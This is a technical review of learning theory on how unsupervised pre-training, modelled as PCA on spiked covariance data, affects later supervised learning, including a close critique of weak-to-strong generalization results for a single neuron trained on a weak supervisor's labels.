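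Rolínek and colleagues' main result is that variational autoencoders (VAEs) tend to remove this ambiguity. A VAE adds random noise to each hidden value before decoding, and its training loss penalizes making the noise small. In the standard design, the noise is independent across hidden units. The designers probably chose this for convenience, but as a side effect, some rotations of the hidden values have a lower loss than others.

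The paper gives an example of a linear decoder with two hidden values. The squared effect of the first on the output is 50 per unit of noise variance, and the second's is 3. The VAE can give most of its limited precision to the first value, and the error due to noise is then proportional to 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. Rotating the hidden values by 45 degrees changes the effects to 30.5 and 22.5. With the same total precision, the error more than doubles, to 52.4. The error is smallest when the effects are as unequal as possible, which requires the decoder's columns to be orthogonal. PCA does something similar when it picks the direction of greatest variance first.

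The proof assumes squared reconstruction error and what Rolínek and colleagues call the polarized regime, in which the network either encodes each hidden value precisely or ignores it. On five datasets, the approximation that this regime justifies was accurate to within 3 per cent for at least 90 per cent of training. For a nonlinear decoder, the result also holds only locally. The columns are orthogonal near each data point but can point in different directions at different points, so there may be no single learned direction v̂.

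The experiments support the mechanism more clearly than the comparison with PCA. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the distance from orthogonality was 0.76 for a common VAE variant and 1.73 when the noise could be correlated across units, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an ordinary VAE scored 1.59 and a random decoder scored 2.11, so the VAE was still far from orthogonal.

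Attention, the component of language models that combines information from different positions in a text, can also perform PCA. Maulen-Soto and Boyer study a single attention layer whose only parameter is a vector μ. The inputs, or tokens, are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance Σ. To reconstruct a token x, the layer takes a weighted average of all tokens in the prompt, with weights that depend on (μ·x) times (μ·x′) for each token x′. As the prompt becomes infinitely long, the output tends to

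cΣμ(μ·x),

where c is a fixed scaling constant. This is a linear function of x, so the layer behaves much like a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit. Maulen-Soto and Boyer prove that gradient training converges from almost every start to a multiple of the top eigenvector, and that after a change of variables its path is a variant of Oja's flow. As in power iteration, the final approach is slow if the top two eigenvalues are close together.

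That theorem requires the eigenvalues of Σ to be distinct, which rules out the spiked covariance I + λvvᵀ, where all but one are equal. In a separate result, each prompt has its own random covariance matrix, drawn from a distribution whose average is a spiked covariance matrix. Training over many such prompts recovers the common spike v.

The conditions are far from those of a real language model. The key and query matrices have rank one, the layer does not transform the tokens before averaging them, and the tokens have no order and no dependence on each other beyond their shared covariance. The theory also uses gradients averaged over the whole distribution of prompts, so the detection threshold plays no role. For finite prompts of length L, one of the error bounds scales as L^(−1/145) times a logarithmic factor, which grows faster than the power of L shrinks at any realistic length. Maulen-Soto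 and Boyer say that convergence is much faster in practice, and in their simulations with 100 tokens per prompt the learned vector aligned with the top eigenvector.

### Word embeddings, one direction at a time

The best evidence from real text comes from word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a vector so that words which often occur near each other have similar vectors. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replace its loss with a simpler approximation that is accurate when the vectors are small. Training then amounts to fitting WWᵀ to a fixed matrix M, where the rows of W are the word vectors. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, the entry of M for words i and j is

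(P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j),

where P_ij is how often the two words occur together and P_iP_j is how often they would do so by chance. A pair that occurs together three times as often as chance has an entry of 1.

While W is small, WWᵀ is negligible and each training step multiplies W by the identity plus a small multiple of M. This is power iteration without the rescaling. The variance of the word vectors along the k-th eigenvector of M grows exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue m_k, then levels off when it reaches m_k. If it starts at s², this takes a time of about

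(1/m_k) ln(m_k/s²).

Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 2 and 1, and the variance starts at one millionth along both eigenvectors. The network learns the top direction at around time 7 and the next at around time 14. Power iteration would converge to the top direction alone, but here growth along that direction levels off while the others continue to grow. If training stops early, the model has learned only the strongest directions.

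Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and the simplified model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. The simplified model correctly completed 65.1 per cent of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", compared with 68.0 per cent for word2vec. Its leading components were similar to word2vec's, and the top three corresponded roughly to people's names, government and geography. By the hundredth, the components no longer had a clear meaning.

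They also computed the best low-rank approximation of M without any training, and it scored 66.3 per cent. The same approximation of the matrix that word2vec would fit exactly if its vectors had enough dimensions scored only 8.4 per cent. Both matrices measure how far word pairs depart from chance, but the second uses a logarithm, which gives extreme values to pairs that rarely occur together. Predicting what a network learns therefore requires knowing which matrix's top eigenvectors it learns. The training objective determines that matrix, and a plausible but wrong choice can give a very poor prediction.

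The concepts in the analogy test did not align with single eigenvectors. The difference between "went" and "going", for example, was spread over a few of the top ones. In the spiked model's terms, the task alignment ρ between such a concept and any one of these eigenvectors is well below 1, though a handful of them together capture most of the concept.

Karkada and colleagues found a spiked model at this level too. They took the difference vectors for about 30 word pairs that share a relation and computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. Most of the eigenvalues followed the Marčenko–Pastur distribution, but one was well above the rest and corresponded to the average difference. As training added more directions, this shared signal first grew stronger relative to the noise, then weakened as the extra directions came to contribute more noise than signal. Accuracy on the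 analogies did not always fall as a result.

The theory assumes the approximate loss, the special weighting of word pairs, small initial weights, and gradients computed over the whole corpus in very small steps. It also uses a single set of vectors where word2vec has two. For random initial weights, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation they believe can be made rigorous, but not a full proof. The weighting is the most restrictive assumption. Without it, they can't say in general which directions the model learns, and the clean separation between learning steps disappears. Word2vec's usual settings come close to satisfying it, which helps explain the good match, but there is no particular reason to expect this of other training objectives.

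### Where the analogy stops

Power iteration can apply the same matrix at every step because each update depends on w only through Sw, and S doesn't change. Even a single hidden layer complicates this. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) studies a linear network with one hidden layer that learns to predict the properties of objects. The data enter through fixed correlation matrices, as in PCA, but the equations for the weights are coupled and contain products of up to three weights. They have a simple solution if learning is slow and the initial weights are small. The network then learns the singular vectors of the input-output correlations, which are the counterpart of eigenvectors for a matrix that isn't symmetric.

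In a deep nonlinear network, each layer's input comes from layers that are also learning, so the covariance of that input changes during training, as does the error signal from the layers above. The gradient of next-token prediction, the usual pre-training task for language models, also changes as the predictions improve, because it depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token. Training therefore does not repeatedly apply a fixed matrix, and no single ratio of eigenvalues sets its speed.

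*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gets closer to language models by treating each context's representation as a free parameter, which removes the deep network. In this setting, concepts emerge as principal components of the statistics linking contexts to next tokens. But the exact solution for how training proceeds relies on small initial weights and on squared error, whereas real language models use cross-entropy. The order of learning also depends on the loss. With one reweighted version of squared error, the model learns all the components at once instead of starting with the strongest.

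Power iteration is therefore a reasonable stand-in for pre-training if the aim is to produce a direction with a chosen overlap with v and test how useful that direction is for a later task. However, the number of power iteration steps is not a useful estimate of how long a real network would need to learn the same direction.

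## Starting supervised training from the learned direction

PCA on unlabelled data gives a direction v̂ near the spike, but the later task requires a direction near the concept v*. Jones-McCormick and colleagues study how many labelled examples it takes to get near v* when training starts from v̂ and when it starts from a random direction.

The learner is a single neuron that outputs f(w·x), where w is a unit vector and f is the same function that generates the labels. For each labelled example, the learner takes a small step of size η against the gradient of the squared error [f(w·x) − y]², then rescales w to length 1. This is online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of labelled examples, N. Training succeeds if the correlation m = w·v* approaches 1.

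### The information exponent

How hard v* is to find from a random start depends on f. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with each other when z is standard normal, and most functions of z are a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The information exponent k of f is the degree of the first polynomial in this sum with a non-zero weight. For f(z) = z³ − 3z the exponent is 3, because f is itself the third Hermite polynomial and so z and z² − 1 have zero weight.

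Suppose first that the inputs have no spike. Then w·x and v*·x are standard normal with correlation m, and the average product of f(w·x) and f(v*·x) is 6m³. Leaving out label noise, the expected squared error is

6 + 6 − 2 × 6m³ = 12(1 − m³).

The slope of the loss has magnitude 36m². In 1,000 dimensions, a random start has m of about 0.03 and a slope of about 0.036. At m = 0.45 the slope is 7.3, about 200 times steeper. A random start therefore lies on a nearly flat part of the loss. A higher exponent k makes that part even flatter, because the slope is proportional to m^(k−1).

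A rough calculation shows how this affects the number of examples. For k = 3, leaving the flat region from a starting correlation m₀ takes a total movement Nη of about 1/m₀, ignoring constants. Each step also adds a random error of length about η√d, and after N steps these errors add up to about η√(Nd), which has to stay small. Together the two conditions require N to be well above d/m₀². For a general exponent of 3 or more the requirement becomes

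N ≫ d / m₀^(2(k−2)).

A random start has m₀ ≈ 1/√d, so the cubic needs more than d² examples and an exponent of 4 needs more than d³. If m₀ is a fixed number such as 0.3, slightly more than order d examples are enough for any exponent. Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove a version of this formula with extra logarithmic factors. They use it to model transfer learning, where the starting direction comes from training on a related task. Their proof follows work by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, who introduced the information exponent in 2021.

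### Adding the spike

When the inputs have a spike, initializing with PCA gives a starting correlation with v* equal to ρ times the overlap. Jones-McCormick and colleagues let the number of unlabelled samples per dimension grow without limit, so the detection threshold does not matter, the overlap tends to 1 and the starting correlation tends to ρ.

SGD started from v̂ then provably recovers v* with slightly more than order d labelled examples, provided ρ is large enough. The condition on ρ comes from the shape of the loss, because the spike has to lie inside a region around v* where the average gradient always moves w closer to v*. The size of this region must not depend on d. The region is an example of an effective region, the set of starting points from which training succeeds. The required ρ depends on f and λ and has to be worked out case by case.

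The proof also assumes that v̂ has the correct sign, which PCA does not determine. The sign matters for the cubic because −v̂ has a correlation of −ρ with the concept and lies outside the region. In practice, one could train from both v̂ and −v̂ and keep the result with the lower error, which at most doubles the work.

If SGD starts from a random direction and uses far fewer than d² examples, it ends with a correlation near zero when f has an information exponent of at least 3 and meets one further condition, which all Hermite polynomials of degree 3 or more satisfy. Like the calculation above, this result assumes steps small enough to keep the random errors under control. For these functions, pre-training therefore reduces the number of labelled examples needed by a factor of nearly d. In 1,000 dimensions, that could mean needing some multiple of a thousand examples instead of some multiple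 of a million, although the theorems don't specify the multiples.

We would expect the factor of d from the calculation without a spike. But the spike also changes the loss in a way that is worse for a random start.

### A trap at zero correlation

The clearest case is ρ = 1, where the spike and the concept are the same direction. Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove that training from a random start fails here however many labelled examples there are, even though the inputs vary most along that direction. Some starts with a fixed positive correlation also fail, and training destroys their initial correlation.

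The loss for the cubic shows why. Without a spike, the neuron's output f(w·x) has an average square of 6 for every w. With a spike equal to v*, the variance of w·x is 1 + λm², and the average square of the output becomes

6 + 18λm² + 27λ²m⁴ + 15λ³m⁶.

Turning w towards the concept v* makes the output larger, which adds a term proportional to m² to the squared error. The benefit of turning comes from the correlation between output and label, which is still proportional to m³. Near zero, m² is much larger than m³, so the loss has a local minimum at m = 0.

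For λ = 0.5, the expected squared error is a constant plus

9m² − 47.25m³ + 6.75m⁴ + 1.875m⁶.

This rises from m = 0 to a peak at about m = 0.13, then falls until m = 1. Training that starts at m = 0.1 returns to m = 0, while training that starts at m = 0.25 reaches v*. PCA finds the spike, which is at m = 1.

The theorem shows that no amount of data helps when the SGD steps are small enough. The random errors in SGD move w along v* by about η√N in total, and the theorem requires this to stay well below d^(−1/3). Under that condition N can even be exponential in d, because the errors are too small in total to carry w over the peak. Larger steps might carry it over, but the theorem does not cover them.

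The theorem also keeps λ fixed as d grows. For a given d, the trap is most troublesome for weak or moderate spikes, because a strong spike can make it very small. For λ = 5, the peak is at about m = 0.011. In 1,000 dimensions, roughly a third of random starts would already be past that peak on the correct side, and with exact gradients they would reach v*.

When ρ is between 0 and 1, how much a larger output raises the loss depends on the overlap between w and the spike v, so SGD first turns w until it is perpendicular to v. This removes the part of w's correlation with v* that came through the spike. SGD then has to find the rest of v* along the flat part of the loss, so a random start still needs at least order d² examples.

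### The simulations

Jones-McCormick and colleagues tested both cases with the cubic in 1,000 dimensions, using 1.5 million labelled examples and a step size of one ten-millionth. They show one run from each starting point.

With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, training from the PCA direction reached v*, while training from a random direction made little or no progress. When the starting correlation was 0.1, it drifted towards zero, and when it was 0.25, training reached v*. This agrees well with the peak at 0.13, which lies between those two values.

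With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.45, the PCA start again reached v* and the random start again went almost nowhere. Two further runs both started with a correlation of 0.25 with v* but behaved very differently. This can happen because the loss penalizes large outputs, which shrinks w's overlap with the spike, whether that overlap is positive or negative. One start was close to the spike but on the far side from v*, so its first steps took it further from v*. The other had a negative overlap with the spike, and shrinking that overlap brought it closer to v*. The starting correlation with v* is therefore not enough to predict whether a run will succeed.

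In a separate experiment, they varied ρ and kept the PCA initialization. Training succeeded for large ρ but failed within the time allowed for small ρ.

Unless the step size is a misprint, the random start's run at ρ = 0.45 was probably too short to succeed with or without a spike, so its failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Jones-McCormick and colleagues chose the settings so that a random start should succeed without a spike. But 1.5 million steps of one ten-millionth add up to a total movement of only 0.15. By the formula for the loss without a spike, that would raise a typical starting correlation from about 0.032 to 0.038. The runs at ρ = 1 don't have this problem, because the gradient there points the wrong way.

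The simulations also do not test the claim that slightly more than order d labels are enough, because the PCA start was given as many labelled examples as the other starts, 1,500 per dimension.

### Pre-training, or any use of the covariance?

All of this compares two starting points for one algorithm. A different algorithm might not need the better start, and in the paper's own example a very simple one works without it.

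The cubic has no linear part when its argument has variance 1. In the spiked model, the variance of v*·x is 1 + λρ², so the labels have a linear trend with slope 3λρ². SGD from a random start can't use this trend, because the variance of w·x is close to 1 and the neuron's output has no linear part. But the trend can be estimated by averaging y times x over the labelled examples. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.45 and no label noise, 50,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions would give a direction whose correlation with v* is about 0.8. Those 50,000 examples are a thirtieth of the number in the simulation, and the method uses no unlabelled data.

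With unlimited data, this average points along Σv* instead of v*, so it tilts towards the spike. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) shows that one large SGD step on a two-layer network learns the same tilted direction, even with many samples per dimension. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the sample covariance corrects the tilt and turns the estimate into ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression. In the paper's model, v* is random and independent of Σ, so the inputs carry no information about the concept. The gain therefore comes entirely from correcting for the covariance, and pre-training could not have provided it.

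For the cubic example, the gap between d and d² is specific to SGD with this neuron and loss, so it does not show that the task is hard without pre-training.

A fairer comparison removes the linear trend. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* by dividing v*·x by its standard deviation before applying f, so the information exponent keeps its usual meaning under a spike. They had already found the same kind of trap for a neuron with the ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero, when training follows the exact gradient, as if data were unlimited. With ρ = 1 and an information exponent of 3, a random start stays at a correlation of about 1/√d forever if λ is between a constant and order √d. If λ is of order d or more, training can succeed, because the problem is then almost one-dimensional.

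They divide w·x by its standard deviation, √(wᵀΣw), before applying the activation. The average squared output is then the same for every w, so the extra loss near the spike disappears. Batch normalization, a common component of neural networks, does something similar. Preconditioning, a further change, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the estimated covariance. This reduces the number of samples needed when the spike is strong, though escaping the trap doesn't require it.

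Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also analyze their method when it starts at the spike, which lets us separate the two effects. The table gives their bounds on the number of labelled samples for an exponent of 3 and a fixed, non-zero ρ, omitting logarithmic factors. Every column uses the normalized neuron, and the last two assume that the learner knows v exactly.

| Spike strength λ | Random start | Random start, preconditioned | Start at v | Start at v, preconditioned |
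|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | d³ | d³ | d | d |
| Order √d | d³ | d² | d² | d |
| Order d | d³ | d | d³ | d |

(The bound for a random start is d³ instead of d² because the learner follows the gradient on the whole dataset, and the proof has to control its error at every w at once.)

Jones-McCormick and colleagues study the case where λ is constant. In that case, using the covariance removes the trap, but the search from a random start is still slow. Starting at the spike cuts the bound from d³ to d, and this gain comes from pre-training. When λ is of order d, a preconditioned learner does as well from a random start as from the spike, so pre-training doesn't improve the rate. These are upper bounds, so the true gaps may be smaller.

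The distinction is also blurred somewhat because the covariance has to be estimated from data. For ReLU with n labelled samples, the theory of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues requires roughly n² samples to estimate it, and they assume that the extra samples are unlabelled. A learner that normalizes with this covariance therefore uses unlabelled data too, but it uses them in the training rule, whereas pre-training uses them to set the starting point.

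Another way to avoid the trap is to change the loss. In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) train a ReLU neuron with plain SGD, without pre-training, estimating the covariance or rescaling w to length 1. They contrast this with the failure that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found when w has a fixed length. But they also use a loss that rewards correlation between output and label and lacks the squared-output term that causes the trap.

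In their simulation with exponent 2, 1,000 dimensions and 40,000 samples, learning was much faster with a spike of strength 6 along v* than with no spike. For exponent 3 and constant λ, their bound from a random start is still about d² samples. Starting at the spike would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of about d, while a fixed spike with a random start reduces it only by a constant factor.

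The case for pre-training seems strongest when the spike is moderate, ρ is well above zero, and the labels have no linear or quadratic trend that a simpler method could use.

### When the spike has nothing to do with the concept

When ρ = 0, pre-training doesn't help, and the spike can also slow training that doesn't start from it. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for phase retrieval, where the labels are y = (v*·x)² plus noise and the spike is perpendicular to v*.

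Their network adds up the squares of many neurons' outputs, and training begins with small weights spread evenly over all directions. By symmetry, three numbers describe its state: its weight on the concept, on the spike and on each remaining direction. With exact gradients and very small steps, these weights initially grow at the following rates:

- 24 along v*;
- 8(1 + λ) along v;
- 8 along every other direction.

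For λ above 2, the useless direction grows fastest. With λ = 10 its rate is 88, so the network's alignment with the concept gets worse at first. Growth along the spike stops once the spike accounts for about a third of the average label. The weight on v* keeps growing, and gradient descent eventually aligns with the concept.

This looks like the opposite of the trap, where SGD moved away from the spike. The two cases differ in their average label. In the cubic example the labels average zero and w has a fixed length, so extra output along the spike only adds error. In phase retrieval the labels average 1 and the network's output starts near zero, so any increase in output reduces the error, and the direction with the most variance increases the output fastest. In the equations, the weight on the spike grows entirely because of the term that fits this average. If the network also had a constant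 term that always matched the average label, only the weight on v* would grow.

Spectral gradient descent avoids the problem in another way. It keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. This is a simplified form of Muon, a recent optimizer that has matched or beaten the widely used Adam in training large networks. Since the size of the gradient along each direction no longer matters, the square roots of the three weights all grow at the same speed. The weights on the spike and the remaining directions then level off at small values, while the weight on v* continues to grow.

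Braun, Bao and colleagues conclude that spectral gradient descent is faster than gradient descent, but their bounds support this only for strong spikes. Gradient descent needs a step size no larger than about 1/λ and takes order λ log d steps. Spectral gradient descent, with the step size in the theorem, takes order √(d + λ) steps. If λ is much smaller than √d/log d, the bound for gradient descent is lower. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove which method is faster.

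The experiments are more favourable to spectral gradient descent. With 300 dimensions, 100 neurons and 1,000 steps on batches of 5,000 examples, gradient descent failed to align for large λ unless the learning rate was small, while spectral gradient descent succeeded over a wider range. In another test, the variances declined gradually and v* lay among the low-variance directions. Gradient descent stayed nearly perpendicular to v*, whereas spectral gradient descent first lost alignment and then gained much more. The training loss was erratic for both. Spectral gradient descent was also more stable on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9 with an irrelevant Gaussian spike added.

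None of these experiments starts from a PCA direction, but they suggest that the choice of optimizer affects how much harm an irrelevant spike does. Comparing only starting points would not reveal this effect.

### What the results depend on

The learner knows f and uses it as the neuron's activation, so the neuron has the same information exponent as f. This is why it misses the linear trend in the cubic example. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues don't assume that f is known. They first train the direction, then fit a second layer of weights to approximate f, and their bounds on the number of samples stay the same.

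Gaussian inputs reduce the whole problem to two numbers, the overlaps of w with v and v*. With other inputs, the loss could depend on other features of w, and the effective region would be harder to describe. The labels also come from the true concept, with noise independent of the input. Yao and colleagues use the same kind of initialization but train on a weak supervisor's labels.

A wide network has many starting directions, one per neuron, and some will be closer to v* than a typical random vector. The benefit is limited in high dimension, since even the best of a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions has a correlation of only about 0.05 with v*. Width can still help by making sure that some neurons start with the right sign.

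The d² barrier for the cubic applies to SGD that sees each example once, and this may be the most important assumption. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites two papers showing that networks can learn single-index polynomials with roughly d samples, up to logarithmic factors, by reusing samples. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi also found in simulations that reusing a batch greatly reduced the number of samples needed. Engineers often make several passes over a small labelled dataset, so in practice pre-training may save much less than a factor of d.

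## Learning from a weak supervisor after simulated pre-training

Yao and colleagues keep the PCA start and online SGD from the last section but replace the true labels with f(v_weak·x), where v_weak is a weak supervisor's imperfect version of v*. The correlation γ = v_weak·v* measures the supervisor's quality. The strong model, or student, is again a single neuron with activation function f.

The student and the supervisor have the same f and the same number of weights, so the student's only advantage is its starting weights. The weak labels contain no random noise, so a student that reaches w = v_weak fits them perfectly and makes all the supervisor's mistakes. To beat the supervisor, the student has to stop at a different w.

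The weak labels also determine the sign of the PCA direction, because v̂ and −v̂ fit them differently. The failure theorem of Jones-McCormick and colleagues implies that, with a number of examples proportional to d, a randomly initialized student would make no progress on a hard concept even with true labels.

### The effective region

A concept is hard here if the first and second derivatives of f both average zero over the actual distribution of z = v*·x, which has variance 1 + λρ². This means that f has an information exponent of at least 3. The theory also requires the first three derivatives of f to be bounded.

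The loss on the true labels has a minimum at v*, where its curvature is at least μ₀, the smaller of the averages of f′(z)² and f′(z)²z²/(1 + λρ²). Because the derivatives are bounded, the curvature changes gradually and stays above μ = μ₀/2 within some distance ζ of v*. The effective region is the set of unit vectors within that distance, or equivalently those whose correlation with v* is at least τ = 1 − ζ²/2.

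Replacing the true labels with weak ones changes the average gradient by at most φ, the supervisor's bias. If r is the distance from w to v*, the pull towards v* inside the region is therefore at least

μr − φ.

Far from v*, the curvature dominates and training moves the student closer. Once r falls to φ/μ, the bias can cancel the pull.

The radius ζ does not depend on the dimension, so in high dimension a good PCA start can land in the region, while a random start almost never does. Yao and colleagues compute the guaranteed radius for three functions at λ = 0.05.

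| Function f | Curvature μ | Radius ζ | Angle from v* | Hard concept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ReLU | 0.25 | 0.106 | 6.1° | No, it has a linear trend |
| tanh(z) − 0.38z | 0.0145 | 0.011 | 0.6° | No, it has a linear trend |
| Smoothed leaky ReLU with its linear trend removed | 0.125 | 0.047 | 2.7° | No, it has a quadratic trend |

The last column checks the paper's examples against its assumptions. Neither tanh(z) − 0.38z nor the leaky ReLU variant meets them all, although the paper presents both as doing so. It offers ReLU only as a baseline. Subtracting 0.38z removes only part of the linear trend of tanh(z), whose average slope here is about 0.60. The leaky ReLU variant has half the second derivative of a softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that curves upwards everywhere, so its second derivative can't average zero. The tanh example is easily repaired by subtracting 0.60z instead.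 The resulting function, tanh(z) − 0.60z, is a hard concept, and the paper's formulas give it a curvature μ of about 0.05 and a radius of about 1.1°.

Stronger spikes make the guarantee narrower, because the formula for ζ includes the limit μ/(2M²(1 + λ) + μ), where M is the largest slope of f and μ can't exceed M²/2. At λ = 15, the value in the main simulations, the radius is therefore at most 0.9° for any function. Yao and colleagues describe these radii as worst-case values and say the real region is much larger. This is plausible because the proof uses the largest derivatives of f anywhere, but the real size has to be judged from the experiments.

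### Four conditions and an error bound

The main theorem assumes that the spike, the task, the supervisor and the step size each meet a condition. It uses one number, α, for both the unlabelled and the labelled examples per dimension, and a step size of δ/d. Leaving out small safety margins, the conditions are:

- **Signal strength:** λ > √((1 + τ²) / (α(1 − τ²))).
- **Task alignment:** ρ ≥ τ√((αλ² + 1) / (αλ² − 1)).
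- **Supervisor bias:** φ ≤ μ√((1 − τ)/2).
- **Step size:** δ ≤ μ(1 − τ)/(7G), where G is about 4M⁴(1 + λ).

The first two conditions ensure that the PCA initialization lies inside the region. The alignment condition requires ρ times the overlap to be at least τ, and the signal condition ensures that some ρ below 1 satisfies this. The other two conditions keep the student inside the region during training.

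Under these conditions, the expected squared distance from v* after T steps is at most

q(2 − 2τ) + (1 − q)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where q = (1 − δμ/d)^T,

plus a term that vanishes in high dimension. At the start q is 1, and the bound is the squared distance from v* to the edge of the region. As q falls towards zero, the bound levels off at a floor with two parts. One comes from the randomness of single-example gradients and shrinks with the step size. The other comes from the supervisor's bias, and neither smaller steps nor more labels reduce it.

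The conditions allow a floor almost as high as the starting value. The first part of the floor is about 1 − τ at the largest permitted step size, and the second part is about 1 − τ at the largest permitted bias. When the step size and bias are both at their limits, the floor is nearly 2 − 2τ, and the theorem guarantees little more than that the student stays in the region. The guarantee is useful only when both are well below their limits.

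The constants are also extreme. For tanh(z) − 0.60z at λ = 0.05, PCA needs more than a million unlabelled examples per dimension to get within 1.1° of v*, even if the spike is exactly v*. At the largest permitted step size, q then takes about 8 million labelled examples per dimension to fall to 0.37. Both totals are proportional to d, as the theorem is meant to show, but they are not a useful guide to how much data a real student would need.

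### The overlap formula

The alignment condition relies on a formula for how well PCA recovers the spike. The proof takes the squared overlap to be

(αλ² − 1) / (αλ² + 1),

whereas the standard result, given earlier, is

(αλ² − 1) / (αλ² + λ).

Both formulas are zero at the detection threshold and agree when λ = 1, but the paper's formula overestimates the overlap for stronger spikes. With λ = 5, 0.2 samples per dimension, ρ = 0.9 and a region with τ = 0.7, it gives an overlap of 0.82 and a starting correlation of 0.73 with v*, which is inside the region. The true overlap is 0.63 and the true starting correlation is 0.57, so the start is outside the region the theorem requires, even though all the stated conditions on the data hold.

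For spikes weaker than 1, the error is in the opposite direction, and the conditions require more data than necessary. Replacing the second 1 in the formula with λ corrects this, and the signal condition becomes αλ²(1 − τ²) > 1 + λτ². The rest of the argument does not depend on the exact expression. The simulations are also unaffected, since both formulas give an overlap above 0.999 with 50 unlabelled samples per dimension and λ = 15.

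### Can the bound show that the student wins?

Weak-to-strong generalization requires the student to do better than the supervisor. The theorem bounds the student's distance from v* and does not directly compare the student with the supervisor, but its inequality allows a comparison.

Suppose the supervisor lies inside the effective region, at distance r from v*. At w = v_weak the student fits the weak labels exactly, so the weak gradient is zero. The guaranteed pull μr − φ therefore can't be positive there, so φ/μ is at least r. The floor in the bound contains 2φ²/μ², so it is at least 2r², twice the supervisor's squared distance from v*. The bound's starting value is even higher, because the bias condition then requires r to be at most half the region's radius. The bound is therefore always above the supervisor's error, so it can't show that the student does better than the supervisor.

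If the supervisor lies outside the region, any student inside it is closer to v* than the supervisor is. But the student then has this advantage, apart from the choice of sign, before it is trained on any weak labels, so training on them only has to preserve it.

It is also doubtful that a supervisor outside the region can meet the bias condition. Consider z³ − 3z without a spike, setting aside that its derivatives are unbounded. Here μ = 9, and at w = v* the weak labels change the gradient by

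18√(1 − 2γ³ + γ⁴).

The condition allows a bias of at most 0.71μ, even for a region that covers half the sphere. This requires γ to be at least about 0.94, and a smaller region requires a better supervisor that lies well inside the region. With γ = 0.5, as in the simulations, the bias is at least 1.8μ. Most of that bias points along v*, and rescaling w removes this part, so a sharper proof might work for weaker supervisors.

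The theorem shows that if a student starts close to the concept and learns from an accurate enough supervisor, it stays close. This is a meaningful result about a non-convex problem, but it does not prove weak-to-strong generalization.

### The simulations

The main experiments use z³ − 3z in 200 dimensions, with λ = 15, PCA on 10,000 unlabelled samples and a supervisor with γ = 0.5. The spike is so easy to find that the student's initial correlation with v* is almost exactly ρ. Yao and colleagues estimate the average gradient from 50,000 samples.

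They measure error as the distance from v*, which is √(2 − 2c) for a unit vector with correlation c. A random direction has an error of about 1.41, and the supervisor has an error of 1.

In the first experiment, they varied ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and trained for 30 steps. The student beat the supervisor only when ρ was above a critical value. Its error stayed at about 1.41 at ρ = 0 and was close to zero at ρ = 1. In the second experiment, they set the starting correlation directly and trained for 2,000 steps. The student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 improved quickly and levelled off, then their error slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's.

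Much of this follows from the starting points. The supervisor's error is 1, so any start with a correlation above 0.5 is already closer to v* than the supervisor is. The starts at 0.7 and 0.9 have errors of 0.77 and 0.45 before training.

Training can still add something, and the geometry shows how. For Gaussian inputs with one spike, the average gradient is always a combination of w, v_weak and v. A student that starts at v therefore stays in the plane containing v and v_weak, and training moves it along the arc between them. In high dimension the errors of v and v_weak are nearly perpendicular to each other if they are independent. Somewhere along the arc they partly cancel, as in an average of two independent measurements, and the student is closer to v* than at either end. The squared correlation at the best point is

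(ρ² + γ² − 2ρ²γ²) / (1 − ρ²γ²).

For a supervisor with γ = 0.5, this gives the following errors.

| Task alignment ρ | Error at the start | Lowest error on the arc | Error at the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1 |

With ρ = 0.4, the student starts out worse than the supervisor and can end up better. With ρ = 0.9, the student can gain little from the supervisor. With ρ = 0.1, almost all the improvement comes from catching up with the supervisor, and the student gains nothing if training stops at the wrong time.

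The arc also explains the late drift in the second experiment. A student that keeps training moves past the best point towards v_weak, where the loss on the weak labels is zero. Burns and colleagues found that early stopping helped in their experiments with language models, and in this model it is essential. The theoretical bound levels off and does not show the drift, but it is consistent with the drift because it lies above the supervisor's error.

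### Sweeps over the four conditions

Another set of simulations varies one condition at a time. The results for signal strength fit the theory of PCA well. With 10,000 samples in 200 dimensions, the detection threshold is about 0.14. At λ = 0.05, PCA returns noise, and the student's error stays near 1.41 for every ρ. At λ = 1 and above, the error falls steadily as ρ rises and eventually drops below the supervisor's.

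With ρ = 0.1, the student failed however large λ was, because the starting correlation can't exceed ρ.

Yao and colleagues also varied γ from 0.05 to 0.95. Better supervisors gave better students, and the error of students with a high ρ fell well below the supervisor's. Students with a poor start learned slowly and, even with a good supervisor, did not get below its error. The comparison itself partly explains this last result, because a supervisor with γ = 0.95 has an error of only 0.32, which leaves little room to do better.

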